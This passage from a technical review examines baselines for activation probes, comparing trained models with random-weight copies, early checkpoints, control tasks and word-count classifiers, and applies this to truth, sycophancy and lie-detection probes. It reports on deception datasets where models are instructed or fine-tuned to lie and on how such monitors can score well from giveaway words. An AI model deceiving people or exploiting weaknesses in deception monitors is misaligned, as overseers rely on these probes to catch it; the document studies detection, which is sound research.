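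The study compared the trained model with three random copies: the model at step 0, before any training; a copy with every weight redrawn at random to match the mean and variance of the trained weights; and a copy redrawn the same way but with the trained embeddings kept. It also ran the trained model on noise, replacing each token's embedding with new random numbers every time the token occurred. This kept all the learned weights but removed any consistent link between a token and its embedding.

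For each autoencoder, Llama-3.1-70B wrote explanations of when 100 randomly chosen latents were active. It then looked at texts with some tokens marked and judged from the explanation whether the marks were in the right places. Heap and colleagues scored these judgements by AUROC. On Pythia-6.9b, the curves for the trained model and the random copies overlapped, while the curve for noise embeddings was near chance. Papernotes, a site that summarizes machine-learning papers, gives these figures:

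| Version of Pythia-6.9b | AUROC of explanations | Difference from trained |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.79 | – |
| Redrawn, trained embeddings kept | 0.87 | +0.08 |
| Redrawn, including embeddings | 0.87 | +0.08 |
| Step 0 | 0.88 | +0.09 |
| Trained, with noise embeddings | 0.50 | −0.29 |

The random copies scored higher than the trained model. The two redrawn copies were closest to it on this measure, but a difference of 0.01 over 100 latents is too small to rank the methods. Heap and colleagues found a clearer order on other measures, where the redrawn copies resembled the trained model more than step 0 did, especially in the size of the latents' activations in the larger models. They suspect this is because the redraw kept the scale of the trained weights. Random copies of the 70-million-weight Pythia got relatively low explanation scores, and the difference from the trained model narrowed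 as the models grew.

The examples suggest why random copies did so well. At layer 12 of the step-0 model, one latent was active on the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or Asics shoes. In a fully redrawn copy, a latent at layer 20 responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Such latents are easy to explain because they follow a single token, and every random copy preserves token identity. The explanations failed with noise embeddings, which do not preserve it.

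Heap and colleagues could tell the trained model from the random copies by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in the trained model but stayed low in the random copies. At layer 20 of the trained model, for instance, one latent responded to parts of surnames, including Dunham, Jolie and Colman, and its explanation still scored 0.90. Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that autoencoders learn something from a trained model, but conclude that an average score for explanations cannot show that they do. A lie-detection probe's AUROC has the same weakness if a few words are enough to predict the label.

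### Control tasks and shuffled labels

Some other controls keep the trained model and change the labels or the probe. Researchers sometimes use them in place of an untrained model, but they test different things.

A control task gives the probe arbitrary labels that it can learn only by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the idea for probes that label each word's part of speech. They assigned every word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on new sentences only if it can identify each word and has memorized its label. They defined selectivity as

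selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, got 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe was hardly better at the real task but much better at memorizing, so its accuracy was weaker evidence about ELMo.

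Hewitt and Liang also tried an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's trained word vectors, an older version of keeping the embeddings and randomizing the rest. A linear probe reached 96.3% on this network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. On the control task, the scores were 75.7% and 65.2%, respectively. Word identity was harder to recover from the trained layer, yet the probe did about as well there, so it was probably using something else, such as a learned representation of grammar. A small gap over an untrained model is therefore weak evidence that the trained model learned nothing relevant, because the probe may be using different information in each model.

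Selectivity can also mislead, because high accuracy on a control task can reflect the activations as well as the probe's capacity to memorize. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model and found 74.48% accuracy on its control task, which made the probe look unselective, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that assigning labels at random does not guarantee that the activations lack the information needed to predict them. Activations that identify each word already contain what is needed to look up its label.

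Shuffling the labels among the examples is different from Hewitt and Liang's control task, though some papers use that name for both. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), for example, permutes the target values ten times and calls the result a control task. In Hewitt and Liang's version, a word has the same label in training and testing, so a probe can learn the pattern. A full shuffle removes that pattern, so a sound procedure should score about 0.5 on held-out examples. A higher score suggests a fault, such as test examples leaking into the training set.

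A full shuffle destroys lexical cues too, so it cannot reveal them. In the invented "secretly" dataset, shuffling would leave the word about equally common under both labels, so the shuffled baseline would be 0.5. A probe that detected only this word would seem to beat that baseline by 0.30.

Shuffling labels within groups can preserve a known cue. If the researcher shuffles labels separately among texts with and without "secretly", the word remains as predictive as before and the baseline is 0.80. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this method for probes that predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. Probes trained on the real labels beat probes trained on labels shuffled within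 each position by an average AUROC of 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Unlike an untrained model, shuffling within groups covers only the cues that a researcher can name.

### Random directions in a trained model

A random direction is a probe with random weights instead of fitted ones, applied to a trained model's activations. Random directions still averaged about 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). That paper proposed finding a truth probe without labels, by looking for a direction that gives consistent answers to a question and its negation.

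Part of the reason is that the evaluation reverses all the predictions if accuracy is below 50%. It does this because, without labels, the method can't determine which end of a direction means "true". Without the reversal, random directions would average an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on any dataset, because w and −w are equally likely and their AUROCs add up to 1.

The reversal alone would add little if the activations had nothing to do with the label. A rough calculation shows what 75% implies. Let B be the squared distance from the mean activation of each class to the midpoint between them, and W the total variance within a class. If the variation within classes spreads over many directions and the scores are roughly normal, the average accuracy after reversal is

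1/2 + arctan(√(B/W))/π

This equals 75% when B = W, meaning the difference between true and false accounts for half the variation in the activations. If B is only a hundredth of W, it is 53%. Random directions therefore do well when that difference accounts for a large share of the variation, and many different probes will then work. On these datasets, researchers found at least 20 probes at right angles to one another with similar accuracy. In one model, removing the first probe's direction from the activations lowered the next probe's accuracy only from 92% to 91%.

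A high score for random directions is a reason not to treat any one direction as the place where a model stores its beliefs. The score is not a floor, because the activations come from a trained model and the label may dominate them if the model has learned the answers. A score near 50% doesn't rule out lexical cues either, since a giveaway word can have its own direction, which a random direction will almost always miss.

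Sparse autoencoders show a similar effect. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fixes parts of the autoencoder at random values and trains the rest on a real model's activations. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 when researchers used a few latents as a probe, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. The language model was trained in both cases, so we can learn little from the small difference about what training the language model contributes.

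### Choosing a comparison

For lie detection, reporting two baselines is probably most informative, one from a fully random copy with matched weights and one from a copy that keeps the trained embeddings. If a probe scored 0.80 on the first, 0.85 on the second and 0.90 on the trained model, learned word similarity would account for about half of the 0.10 gap and the trained blocks for the rest. An early checkpoint can also help separate factual knowledge from general language competence.

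| Comparison | Token identity | Learned word similarity | Trained weight scale | Learned syntax | What a gap over it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-0 checkpoint | Kept | Removed | Removed | Removed | Some effect of training, possibly only the change in weight scale |
| All weights redrawn with matched mean and variance | Kept | Removed | Kept on average | Removed | An effect of how training arranged the weights |
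| Each matrix shuffled | Kept | Removed | Kept, including extreme values | Removed | The same, without a difference in extreme values |
| Trained embeddings, random blocks | Kept | Kept | Depends on how the blocks are drawn | Removed | A contribution from the trained blocks beyond word meanings |
| Early checkpoint | Kept | Partly kept | Partly kept | Partly kept | Something the model learned after that step |
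| Rotated activations, linear probe refitted | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Nothing, because the gap is always about zero |

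## Truth probes on random weights and through pretraining

Truth probes do little better than guessing on a random-weight model, at least when the words of a statement don't reveal its label. In one test, AUROC fell from 1.0 on the trained model to between 0.50 and 0.58 on a copy with random weights. At checkpoints from the first 1,000 steps of pretraining, Pythia-6.9B can complete almost no facts, and a truth probe scores slightly below chance. Fact completion and the probe's score then both rise for most of the remaining training.

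### A random-weight Llama

A truth probe's accuracy could come from what the model has learned, or training the probe could produce a "truth direction" from whatever features it is given. To find out which, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and ran it on statements about animal classes, such as "The trout is a fish". They trained four kinds of probe on the last token's activations at layer 12, using 70% of the statements, and tested them on the other 30%.

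| Probe | How it separates true from false | AUROC, random weights | AUROC, trained weights | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Makes the training labels as probable as possible | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Linear support vector machine | Leaves the widest margin between the two groups | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Mass-mean | Uses the direction from the average false activation to the average true one | 0.58 | 1.0 | 0.42 |
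| MLP | Fits a small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries | 0.52 | 1.0 | 0.48 |

The MLP can respond to combinations of words, so it isn't subject to the limit on what a linear probe can read from a sum of word vectors. It still scored only 0.52, because it had no information about which of the new statements were true.

Bao and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates the truth direction. That seems right for these statements, since a drop from 1.0 to about 0.5 is hard to explain otherwise. However, they report only one dataset, one layer and one score per probe, with no repeats using other random weights. Probes on random weights could score differently on their other topics, which include cities, inventors and chemical elements. They also chose layer 12 because it separated true from false statements best in the trained model, and there is no reason to expect a random-weight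 copy to score highest at the same layer.

The 0.58 could be noise or a weak lexical cue. If a probe has no information and the test set contains n₁ true and n₀ false statements, its AUROC has a standard error of

√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 · n₁ · n₀))

With 25 statements of each type, the standard error is 0.08, so a score of 0.58 would be unremarkable. With 250 of each, the standard error falls to 0.026, and the same score would be about three standard errors above chance. Repeating the test with new weights and new splits would show whether the score reflects chance or a real cue, because a real cue would raise most of the scores.

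Bao and colleagues also ran a test on trained models that helps interpret the gap. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated versions of those statements. A probe that relies on words should rank the negated versions backwards, because adding "not" reverses every label but changes every score by about the same amount. An AUROC of 0.80 on the affirmative statements would become 0.20 on the negated ones. A probe that detects whether "trout" and "fish" belong together has the same weakness, and a trained model can easily supply that association.

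The probes beat 0.5 on none of the six topics with Llama-2-7B, on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. So when probes do better on a weaker model than on its untrained copy, the difference may come from learned associations between words, which are a kind of knowledge but not a general representation of truth.

### Why some floors are below chance

In a similar test on another model, some probes did worse than guessing, which is puzzling. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) investigated why linear probes on trained models can recover the XOR of two unrelated features, which is true when exactly one of them is present. A linear probe cannot recover an XOR from a sum of word vectors, for the same reason that it cannot separate the four statements about capitals. To see how much depended on training, Marks repeated the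 experiments on a shuffled LLaMA-2-13B.

Marks used 1,500 statements about which country a city is in and 1,500 negated ones. He trained logistic regression on 80% of each set and tested it on the rest. The probe had 5,120 weights and was trained on only 2,400 statements, so it could fit almost any pattern of labels. On the shuffled network, accuracy was below 50% in some categories. Guessing on 600 test statements would give a standard error of only about 2 percentage points, so scores well below 50% need an explanation other than chance.

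Marks traced them to how the data were split. Suppose a dataset has ten statements about India, five true and five false, and a random split puts eight in the training set and two in the test set. If the probe can use only the word "India", it gives both test statements whichever label was more common in training.

| Test set | Training set | Probability | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 true | 3 true, 5 false | 2/9 | 0% |
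| 1 true, 1 false | 4 true, 4 false | 5/9 | 50% |
| 2 false | 5 true, 3 false | 2/9 | 0% |

The average accuracy is 5/9 × 50%, or about 28%. Accuracy can never exceed 50%, because a surplus of true statements in training leaves a surplus of false ones for the test. The effect shrinks as the number of statements grows. With 1,000 statements about India and the same 80/20 split, average accuracy would be about 47.5%. But a dataset of cities has only a few statements for most of its names, and small imbalances in many words can add up.

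Marks built a larger dataset of 10,000 synthetic inputs, mainly to confirm that very low scores don't occur with more data. Each input consisted of text generated by LLaMA-13B, then either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, then "true" or "false", and finally "banana" or "shed". Separate probes used the last token's activation to identify which option appeared in each of the three places. Marks did not regard this mainly as a test of what random networks represent, and the likelihood label would be a poor guide to that because the most likely next token is often a common word, which even a random network can identify.

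One reader of the post suggested drawing the training and test sets independently, with replacement. In the example, a probe that uses only "India" would then average exactly 50%, because the test labels would no longer depend on the training labels. But if 500 training and 100 test examples were drawn from each set of 1,500, as the reader proposed, about 28% of the test examples would also be in the training data. A probe that had memorized its training examples would get these right and guess on the others, for an accuracy of about 64%, so the fix could make the baseline too high instead of too low.

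Balancing the split directly is safer. If four true and four false statements about India go into training, the test set has one of each and the accuracy is 50%. Researchers can also keep all the statements about a country on the same side of the split, so that the probe never learns a misleading weight for a word in the test set. An unbalanced split can also inflate the gap between the trained and untrained models. If a probe scores 0.90 on the trained model and 0.40 on the untrained one, the gap is 0.50, although the probe on the trained model is only 0.40 better than guessing.

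Marks's copy may also have kept more of the trained model's structure than a fully shuffled network would. The procedure permuted each weight matrix along its last dimension, which could mean a separate permutation for each row or the same one for all rows. If all rows shared the same permutation, the word vectors would keep their lengths and the angles between them, so words with similar meanings would still have similar vectors.

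### Pythia from step 0 to step 143,000

Checkpoints saved during pretraining show how probe accuracy changes between random weights and the finished model. In an early study, *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on 360 checkpoints of Amber, an open model with 7 billion weights. One of their five datasets was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that test whether a model answers truthfully. Probe accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated, and was highest in the middle layers. They also took a direction from a checkpoint halfway through pretraining and added it to the activations of the finished chat model, which raised the model's combined score for truthful and informative answers from 0.37 to 0.68.

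Ravfogel and colleagues tracked learned facts and probe scores across 15 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, starting at step 0. They used CounterFact, a set of simple factual statements, such as which language a person speaks. Each input joined four statements, the first three of which were either all true or all false. The probe used the model's activations to predict which. Unlike an ordinary truth probe's label, this label therefore describes the context rather than the final statement.

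Ravfogel and colleagues also recorded how often the model's top prediction completed the final statement correctly, which they call memorization. Their third measure was the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. They compared this entropy after false and true contexts.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC | Entropy difference between contexts |
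|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.383 | 0.001 |
| 512 | 0.0% | 0.435 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 | 0.219 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.648 | 0.217 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.667 | 0.286 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 | 0.355 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.759 | 0.329 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.799 | 0.419 |
| 120,000 | 84.2% | 0.835 | 0.536 |
| 130,000 | 85.8% | 0.783 | 0.565 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 | 0.518 |

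The probe passed 0.5 only after the model had started to learn the facts. Pretraining changed a great deal in the first 1,000 steps, including the size of the weights and the model's knowledge of common words, but the probe still could not tell whether the context was true. This timing is better evidence that factual knowledge plays a role than a comparison of only the first and last checkpoints would be.

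The score at step 0 is well below 0.5. A balanced dataset with an unbalanced split could explain this, as it did for Marks's city statements, and so could a small test set. Later in the series, the score falls from 0.835 to 0.783 between two neighbouring checkpoints and then recovers to 0.831, so differences of about 0.05 may be noise. The early rise from 0.383 to 0.467 is not much larger, so it is weak evidence that the model was learning about truth.

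The size of the gain depends considerably on the baseline. The final score is 0.448 above step 0, 0.364 above step 1,000 and 0.331 above chance. If the split caused the low early scores, chance is the fairest baseline, because a trained model's knowledge of the facts would largely override the misleading word weights that lowered those scores.

### The two-phase account

Ravfogel and colleagues propose that a model trained only to predict text would represent truth because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that tracks whether the text so far has been truthful can then predict the rest more accurately.

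They found some support for this in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event really happened. About 2.1% of the events with a definite label were false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if the labels were independent. The pattern also affects a trained model's predictions. Llama-3-8B assigned about 4.5 times as much probability to the correct answer after two true statements as after two false ones.

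To study the process in isolation, Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of two subject–attribute pairs, such as "France Paris Italy Rome". In most sequences, both attributes are correct, and in the others both are random. Suppose that 99% of the sequences are true. A network that has memorized the facts but ignores the first pair can do no better than give the correct second attribute a probability of about 99% every time. If there are many possible attributes, checking the first pair reduces its average prediction loss by

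−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

The saving would be a full bit if half the sequences were true. Training therefore puts strong pressure on the network to memorize the facts and much weaker pressure on it to represent truth.

Within 1,000 batches, the network completed more than 99% of the true sequences correctly, and it was just as confident of the correct attribute in false sequences. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, a linear probe suddenly became able to separate true from false sequences. At about the same time, the network became less confident of the correct attribute after a false pair. Raising the share of true sequences delayed this second phase, and at 100% it didn't occur. Small transformers trained on CounterFact sentences also memorized the facts before a linear probe could separate true from false sentences.

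Here a network has learned the facts but its truth probe fails, so probe accuracy near chance doesn't prove that a model lacks the facts. The model may have stored "France–Paris" in a form that lets it complete a sentence about France's capital, without yet representing whether a given completion is right.

Pythia follows the account only loosely. Its memorization rose quickly and then leveled off, while the entropy difference continued to grow. But there was no period when it had memorized most of the facts and the probe was still at chance, since both measures had begun to rise by step 3,000. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because a real model is trained on new facts throughout, so some facts are in the second phase while others are still in the first. In their toy network, normalization makes truth readable, but they found no sign of this in Pythia, where the signal grew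 gradually over many layers.

There is still some evidence of a delay. At step 5,000, Pythia completed 43.5% of the facts, but the probe scored only 0.648, even though recognizing one statement in the context would have been enough to classify it. So the toy network's learning order may hold for individual facts, even if the mechanism is different.

### Truth probes on OLMo-3

OLMo is a family of language models whose developers publish checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained linear truth probes on several checkpoints of OLMo-3 using a million labelled statements from a database of facts. The statements come in minimal pairs, and the relations in the test set, such as "is married to", don't appear in the training set. Probe error (1 − AUROC) falls from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.111 in the released 7B base model. The table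 converts their errors to AUROC.

| Checkpoint | OLMo-3 7B | OLMo-3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 steps (7B) or 15,000 steps (32B) | 0.714 | 0.823 |
| End of the first stage of pretraining | 0.849 | 0.897 |
| End of the second stage | 0.895 | – |
| Released base model | 0.889 | 0.928 |

The score keeps rising long after the early steps, and post-training raised it slightly more, to 0.904 for the 7B model and 0.938 for the 32B model. These figures are probably more precise than Pythia's, because the test set has 36,000 statements. They also concern the truth of the statement itself. But the series has no step-0 score, so we cannot calculate a gap.

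Wu and Wei's results for Qwen2.5 models give a rough idea of how low an untrained model might score. The same kind of probe scored only 0.52 to 0.60 at the first layer of those models, where the network has done little to combine words. If an untrained OLMo-3 7B scored in that range, the total gain from training would be 0.29 to 0.37, and about 40% to 53% of that gain would have come by step 10,000.

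Two relations in the test set, given names and subclasses, could let an untrained model score slightly above 0.5. A classifier that received one statement at a time reached 0.85 on given names, because the spelling often reveals the answer. For example, "Gen'ichi" fits Genichi Kawakami better than "Angelo" does. The classifier reached 0.61 on subclasses. A random network might detect some of this overlap after normalization, because a token that appears in both the name and the answer makes the sum of their vectors longer.

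### Step 0 and word counts in OLMo-2

An older OLMo model has both a step-0 score and a word-count baseline, but for probes that detect moral content instead of truth. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) probed OLMo-2 1B every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000. The main dataset has 240 pairs of sentences, and the sentences in each pair differ by one word, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman".

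Averaged over the model's 16 layers, probe accuracy was 58.6% at step 0, 73.1% at step 1,000 and 94.2% at step 4,000, after which it hardly changed. A classifier that used only word counts reached 86%. At step 36,000, probe accuracy was 95.3%, which was 37 points above the untrained network but only about 9 points above the word-count classifier.

The untrained network missed much of the lexical signal, even though its activations should preserve the words. Several features of the set-up may have contributed. Reblitz-Richardson averaged the activations over the whole sentence, so the one word that mattered was a small part of the input. The probe was trained for a fixed 50 passes over the data, which may be too few when activations are small, as they usually are in an untrained network. Averaging the scores over layers also hides the best layer's score. A low score on an untrained network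 therefore doesn't prove that a dataset is free of lexical cues. A word-count classifier is a quick way to check for them.

The two baselines agreed more closely on a dataset designed to make individual words less useful. The sentences in each pair describe the same action but differ in a milder word, such as one that gives the motive. For example, one pair contains "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother" and the same sentence with "humiliate" in place of "protect". Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three types of pair and tested it on a fourth, which shares almost none of the deciding words with the other three.

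| Source of the probe's input | Accuracy on the held-out type |
|---|---|
| Word counts | 60% |
| OLMo-2 1B, step 0 | 55% |
| Step 2,000 | 67% |
| Step 5,000 | 78% |
| Step 36,000 | 83% |

For the milder moral pairs, most of the gain came between steps 2,000 and 9,000, later than for single moral words. Across these tasks and the sentiment and grammar tasks, probes reached 70% average accuracy earlier when the word-count baseline was higher. They did so at step 1,000 for moral words (baseline 86%), 2,000 for sentiment (80%), 5,000 for the milder moral pairs (63%) and 6,000 for grammar (59%). An early rise in a probe's score may therefore mean only that the model has learned to represent words well. Using a checkpoint from that period as the baseline can remove this effect from the gap between the baseline and the trained model.

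### When a checkpoint stops being a fair comparison

An early checkpoint can stand in for a model without beliefs only while it has learned almost none of the facts in the probe's dataset. Pythia-6.9B meets this condition on CounterFact at step 1,000 but not at step 3,000. The entropy difference supports this, because false contexts had almost no effect on the model's uncertainty at step 1,000 but a clear effect at step 3,000.

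A simple calculation shows how much a little knowledge can distort the floor. Suppose that the checkpoint knows a share m of the facts. Suppose also that the probe gives a high score to every true statement the model knows, a low score to every false one, and random scores in between to the rest. A comparison between a true and a false statement then comes out right if the model knows at least one of them, and half the time otherwise. The AUROC is

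1 − (1 − m)²/2

For small m, this is roughly 0.5 + m. A checkpoint that knows 1% of the facts can raise the floor to about 0.51, which hardly matters, but one that knows 24% can raise it to 0.71.

The limit is higher for Pythia's labels, because one familiar statement can reveal whether the whole context is true. With three statements before the last one, knowing 0.6% of the facts could raise the AUROC by about 0.02, and knowing 24.2% could raise it to about 0.91. The score at step 3,000 was only 0.587, so much of this knowledge was not yet available to the probe. Part of that score probably still comes from facts the model had learned.

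Memorization is a better basis for choosing the checkpoint than the probe score. If researchers chose a checkpoint because its probe score was close to 0.5, they would be selecting for the low baseline they wanted to find. A low probe score can also have other causes, such as too few labels. Wu and Wei found that a probe trained on 32 labels, with access to every layer, was near chance on all the Qwen2.5 models, including one with 72 billion weights.

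Counting correct completions can still overstate or understate what a model has learned. If a quarter of the people in a dataset speak French, a model that always predicts "French" completes a quarter of the statements correctly without any information about the individuals. Some of Pythia's 24.2% at step 3,000 could come from such guesses. Conversely, a model may assign "Paris" a much higher probability than "Rome" after "The capital of France is" but rank "the" or "a" above both. Its completion would be counted as incorrect, even though its probabilities distinguish the true version from the false one.

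A more direct check compares the probabilities that the checkpoint gives to the true and false answers in each pair. A model that has not learned the facts should give the true answer the higher probability in about half of the pairs, if each answer appears equally often in true and false statements. Otherwise, a model could score above half just by favoring common words. The check needs no probe and tests the same distinction that a truth probe must make.

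Researchers have to find the boundary separately for each model and dataset. Models differ in size, training data and the amount of text per step, so step 1,000 of Pythia has no exact equivalent in OLMo. OLMo-3 7B was probably past the boundary by step 10,000, given its AUROC of 0.714. Models also tend to learn facts earlier when they appear often in the training text, so a checkpoint that has already learned the capitals of Europe may still be a fair comparison for the birthplaces of minor politicians.

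## Deception datasets whose labels can be read from the words

Truth probes score close to chance on random-weight models because their test statements are balanced. "Paris" appears in about as many true statements as false ones, so the word alone doesn't predict the label. Deception datasets seldom have this balance. Language models rarely lie unprompted, so researchers tell them to lie or give them a role with a reason to, and those instructions usually stay in the text. An untrained copy of the model still encodes the words in its activations, so a deception probe's floor, meaning its score on that untrained copy, may be far above 0.5. Nobody appears to have published such a floor. The closest evidence comes from classifiers that only count words, which score between 0.70 and 1.00 on publicly available safety datasets.

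### Where the cues come from

The system prompt is the most obvious place where wording can reveal the label. To study role-play, von Klinski and colleagues asked three models factual questions and collected 8,916 replies. The truthful replies all follow the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and the false ones follow prompts such as "You are a staunch flat-earther". A classifier that only checked the prompt for the word "helpful" would score an AUROC of 1.0. A probe trained and tested on a random-weight model's activations for these conversations should come close, because the prompt's words contribute to every later activation.

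The training data for Apollo Research's probe contain a similar cue, because they pair the same facts with an instruction either to be honest or to deceive. When von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they first used a standard rule for choosing the layer, taking the earliest one with the best score on held-out training data. This gave layer 4 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. No later layer separated the two kinds of training context better, as one would expect if the words "honest" and "dishonest" were enough to tell them apart. But on the persona replies, whose prompts don't use those words, the layer-4 probe scored only 0.645, against 0.862 for a probe at layer 22.

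The reply can also reveal the label, sometimes because of how researchers define a lie. In one part of Liars' Bench, the model says whether it knows how to do something hazardous, and its reply counts as deceptive if it denies knowledge it has. Every lie is therefore a denial, so if 40% of the honest replies were admissions, a classifier that only detected denials would have an AUROC of 0.70.

A model that admits to lying is being honest but uses the vocabulary of deception. Cooney and colleagues deliberately included such confessions. Their probe takes its input from the model's answer to "did you lie in the last message?", and their training prompts tell the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. An order to lie therefore doesn't determine the answer. But they discarded honest examples that ended in a confession, so a "yes" appears only after a lie. If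 half the lies ended in a confession, the answer alone would give an AUROC of 0.75. The order to lie also remains in the system prompt and perfectly predicts the label.

Style is harder to control. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, competed in Aletheia's Quest, a July 2026 lie-detection contest. The organizers had fine-tuned several models to lie in different ways, and one version of Gemma answered that Somalia was "a delicious type of pasta". The word "delicious" could itself hint that the answer is a lie, because it would rarely appear in an honest answer about Somalia.

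A probe can use topic to separate honest from deceptive examples when the two come from different sources. Apollo Research compared deceptive replies with ordinary chat and also with honest replies in the same scenarios. A probe that only detected the topic of insider trading would do well on the comparison with ordinary chat but fail on the one with honest replies.

An untrained network's activations can reveal even the length of a text, although no single word encodes it. Suppose that every conversation begins with the same 20 tokens of formatting. If attention averages over all the tokens so far, the formatting makes up 40% of the average at the end of a 50-token text but only 20% at the end of a 100-token text. A linear probe can use that share to rank texts by length. If the lies in a dataset are longer than the honest replies, the probe can then tell many of the lies from the honest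 replies without responding to any word in them.

### What word counts achieve

A word-count classifier is the cheapest way to measure such cues. It represents each text by the number of times each word occurs and fits a linear classifier to these counts, ignoring word order. Many versions use TF-IDF, which multiplies each count by

log(number of texts / number of texts that contain the word)

This gives rare words more weight and gives none to a word that every text contains.

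Wu and Wei ran their probes on 26 public safety datasets and could score a word-count classifier on 14 of them. They kept related examples, such as those from the same conversation or template, together when they split the data for testing, but the classifier still scored between 0.70 and 1.00 on all 14. A probe that used all the layers of Qwen2.5-7B scored between 0.898 and 1.000 with the most training labels, and it reached 0.90 on seven of the datasets with only 32 labels. Wu and Wei excluded another dataset because it used a single template and 53.6% of its labels leaked from the training set to the test set.

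Most of these datasets concern harmful requests, jailbreaks or toxic language. Only one of the 26 is about deception, and one is about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. The scores show that lexical cues are common in safety data, but they don't show what score is typical for deception datasets.

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to deception. It reports results for TF-IDF classifiers trained to tell sycophantic replies from others by their text. For Gemma-3-12B, these classifiers scored 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on matters of opinion, and probes on the model's activations scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher. For Llama-3.1-8B, the classifiers scored 0.88 and 0.84, and the probes scored 0.03 to 0.08 higher. Gemma's probes beat chance by more than 0.4, but the words alone could account for nearly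 all of that margin.

The probe and the word-count classifier may use different information despite their similar scores. The probe might detect agreement with a false claim, and that agreement might also have a typical wording. But the score can't show this, because a probe that detected only the wording would do nearly as well.

The word-count score depends on the task and on how many labels the classifier gets. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier scored 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreaks, where slurs and stock phrases often reveal the label. It scored 0.83 on sentiment, where phrases such as "not bad" mislead a classifier that ignores how words combine. A method that used a model's activations scored 0.97 on the same task. On toxicity, TF-IDF scored 0.904 with about 5,000 training labels but 0.836 with 500, so a comparison with a probe is fair only if both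 use the same number of labels.

### The missing untrained scores

A search found no deception probe that researchers had also scored on a random-weight copy of its own model. EleutherAI's account of the competition covers about 290 detector modules and 27 test datasets, but its comparisons include no untrained model. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) uses seven kinds of probe, all on activations from trained models. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) ran two checks on the trained models, removing the directions its deception probes had found and tracing which parts of the input affected the result.

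Boxo and colleagues had models argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions and trained a probe at every layer to tell the arguments apart. Accuracy was near 50% in the early layers and highest about two-thirds of the way through the network. If the arguments contained an obvious giveaway word, a probe might have found it in the early layers, so the low early accuracy is indirect evidence that the untrained-model baseline for this dataset may be low.

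However, early layers are an imperfect substitute for an untrained model. *Caught in the Act* used only the activation at the final position, and a trained model's early layers may not have moved much information about the rest of the text there. In a random-weight network, attention averages over the whole text from the first layer on, so a probe could detect words that the early-layer probes missed.

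The floor will also depend on whether the probe is trained and tested on the same dataset. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on each of their ten deception datasets and scored at least 0.993 on nine of them, while probes trained on simple facts with Apollo Research's recipe averaged 0.689. Moustafa and colleagues found a larger difference on four parts of Liars' Bench. Probes trained and tested on the same part averaged 0.93, and those trained elsewhere averaged between 0.41 and 0.48, depending on the type of probe.

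One explanation is that models represent different kinds of deception differently, as Natarajan and colleagues argue. Another is that each dataset has its own giveaway words, which a probe can learn but can't use on other datasets. Untrained copies of the models could help distinguish these explanations. If probes on them also scored near 1.0 within the datasets, a probe could reach those scores without any representation of deception. Scores near 0.5 would mean that the original probes must have used something the models acquired in training.

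Word-count classifiers also tend to transfer badly. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes one that was trained on synthetic conversations and did much worse than an activation probe on other datasets. A high score on new data is therefore harder to attribute to words than one on data from the same source as the training set. Words may still contribute to the score, because the new data may share some vocabulary with the training set.

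### False alarms and role-play failures

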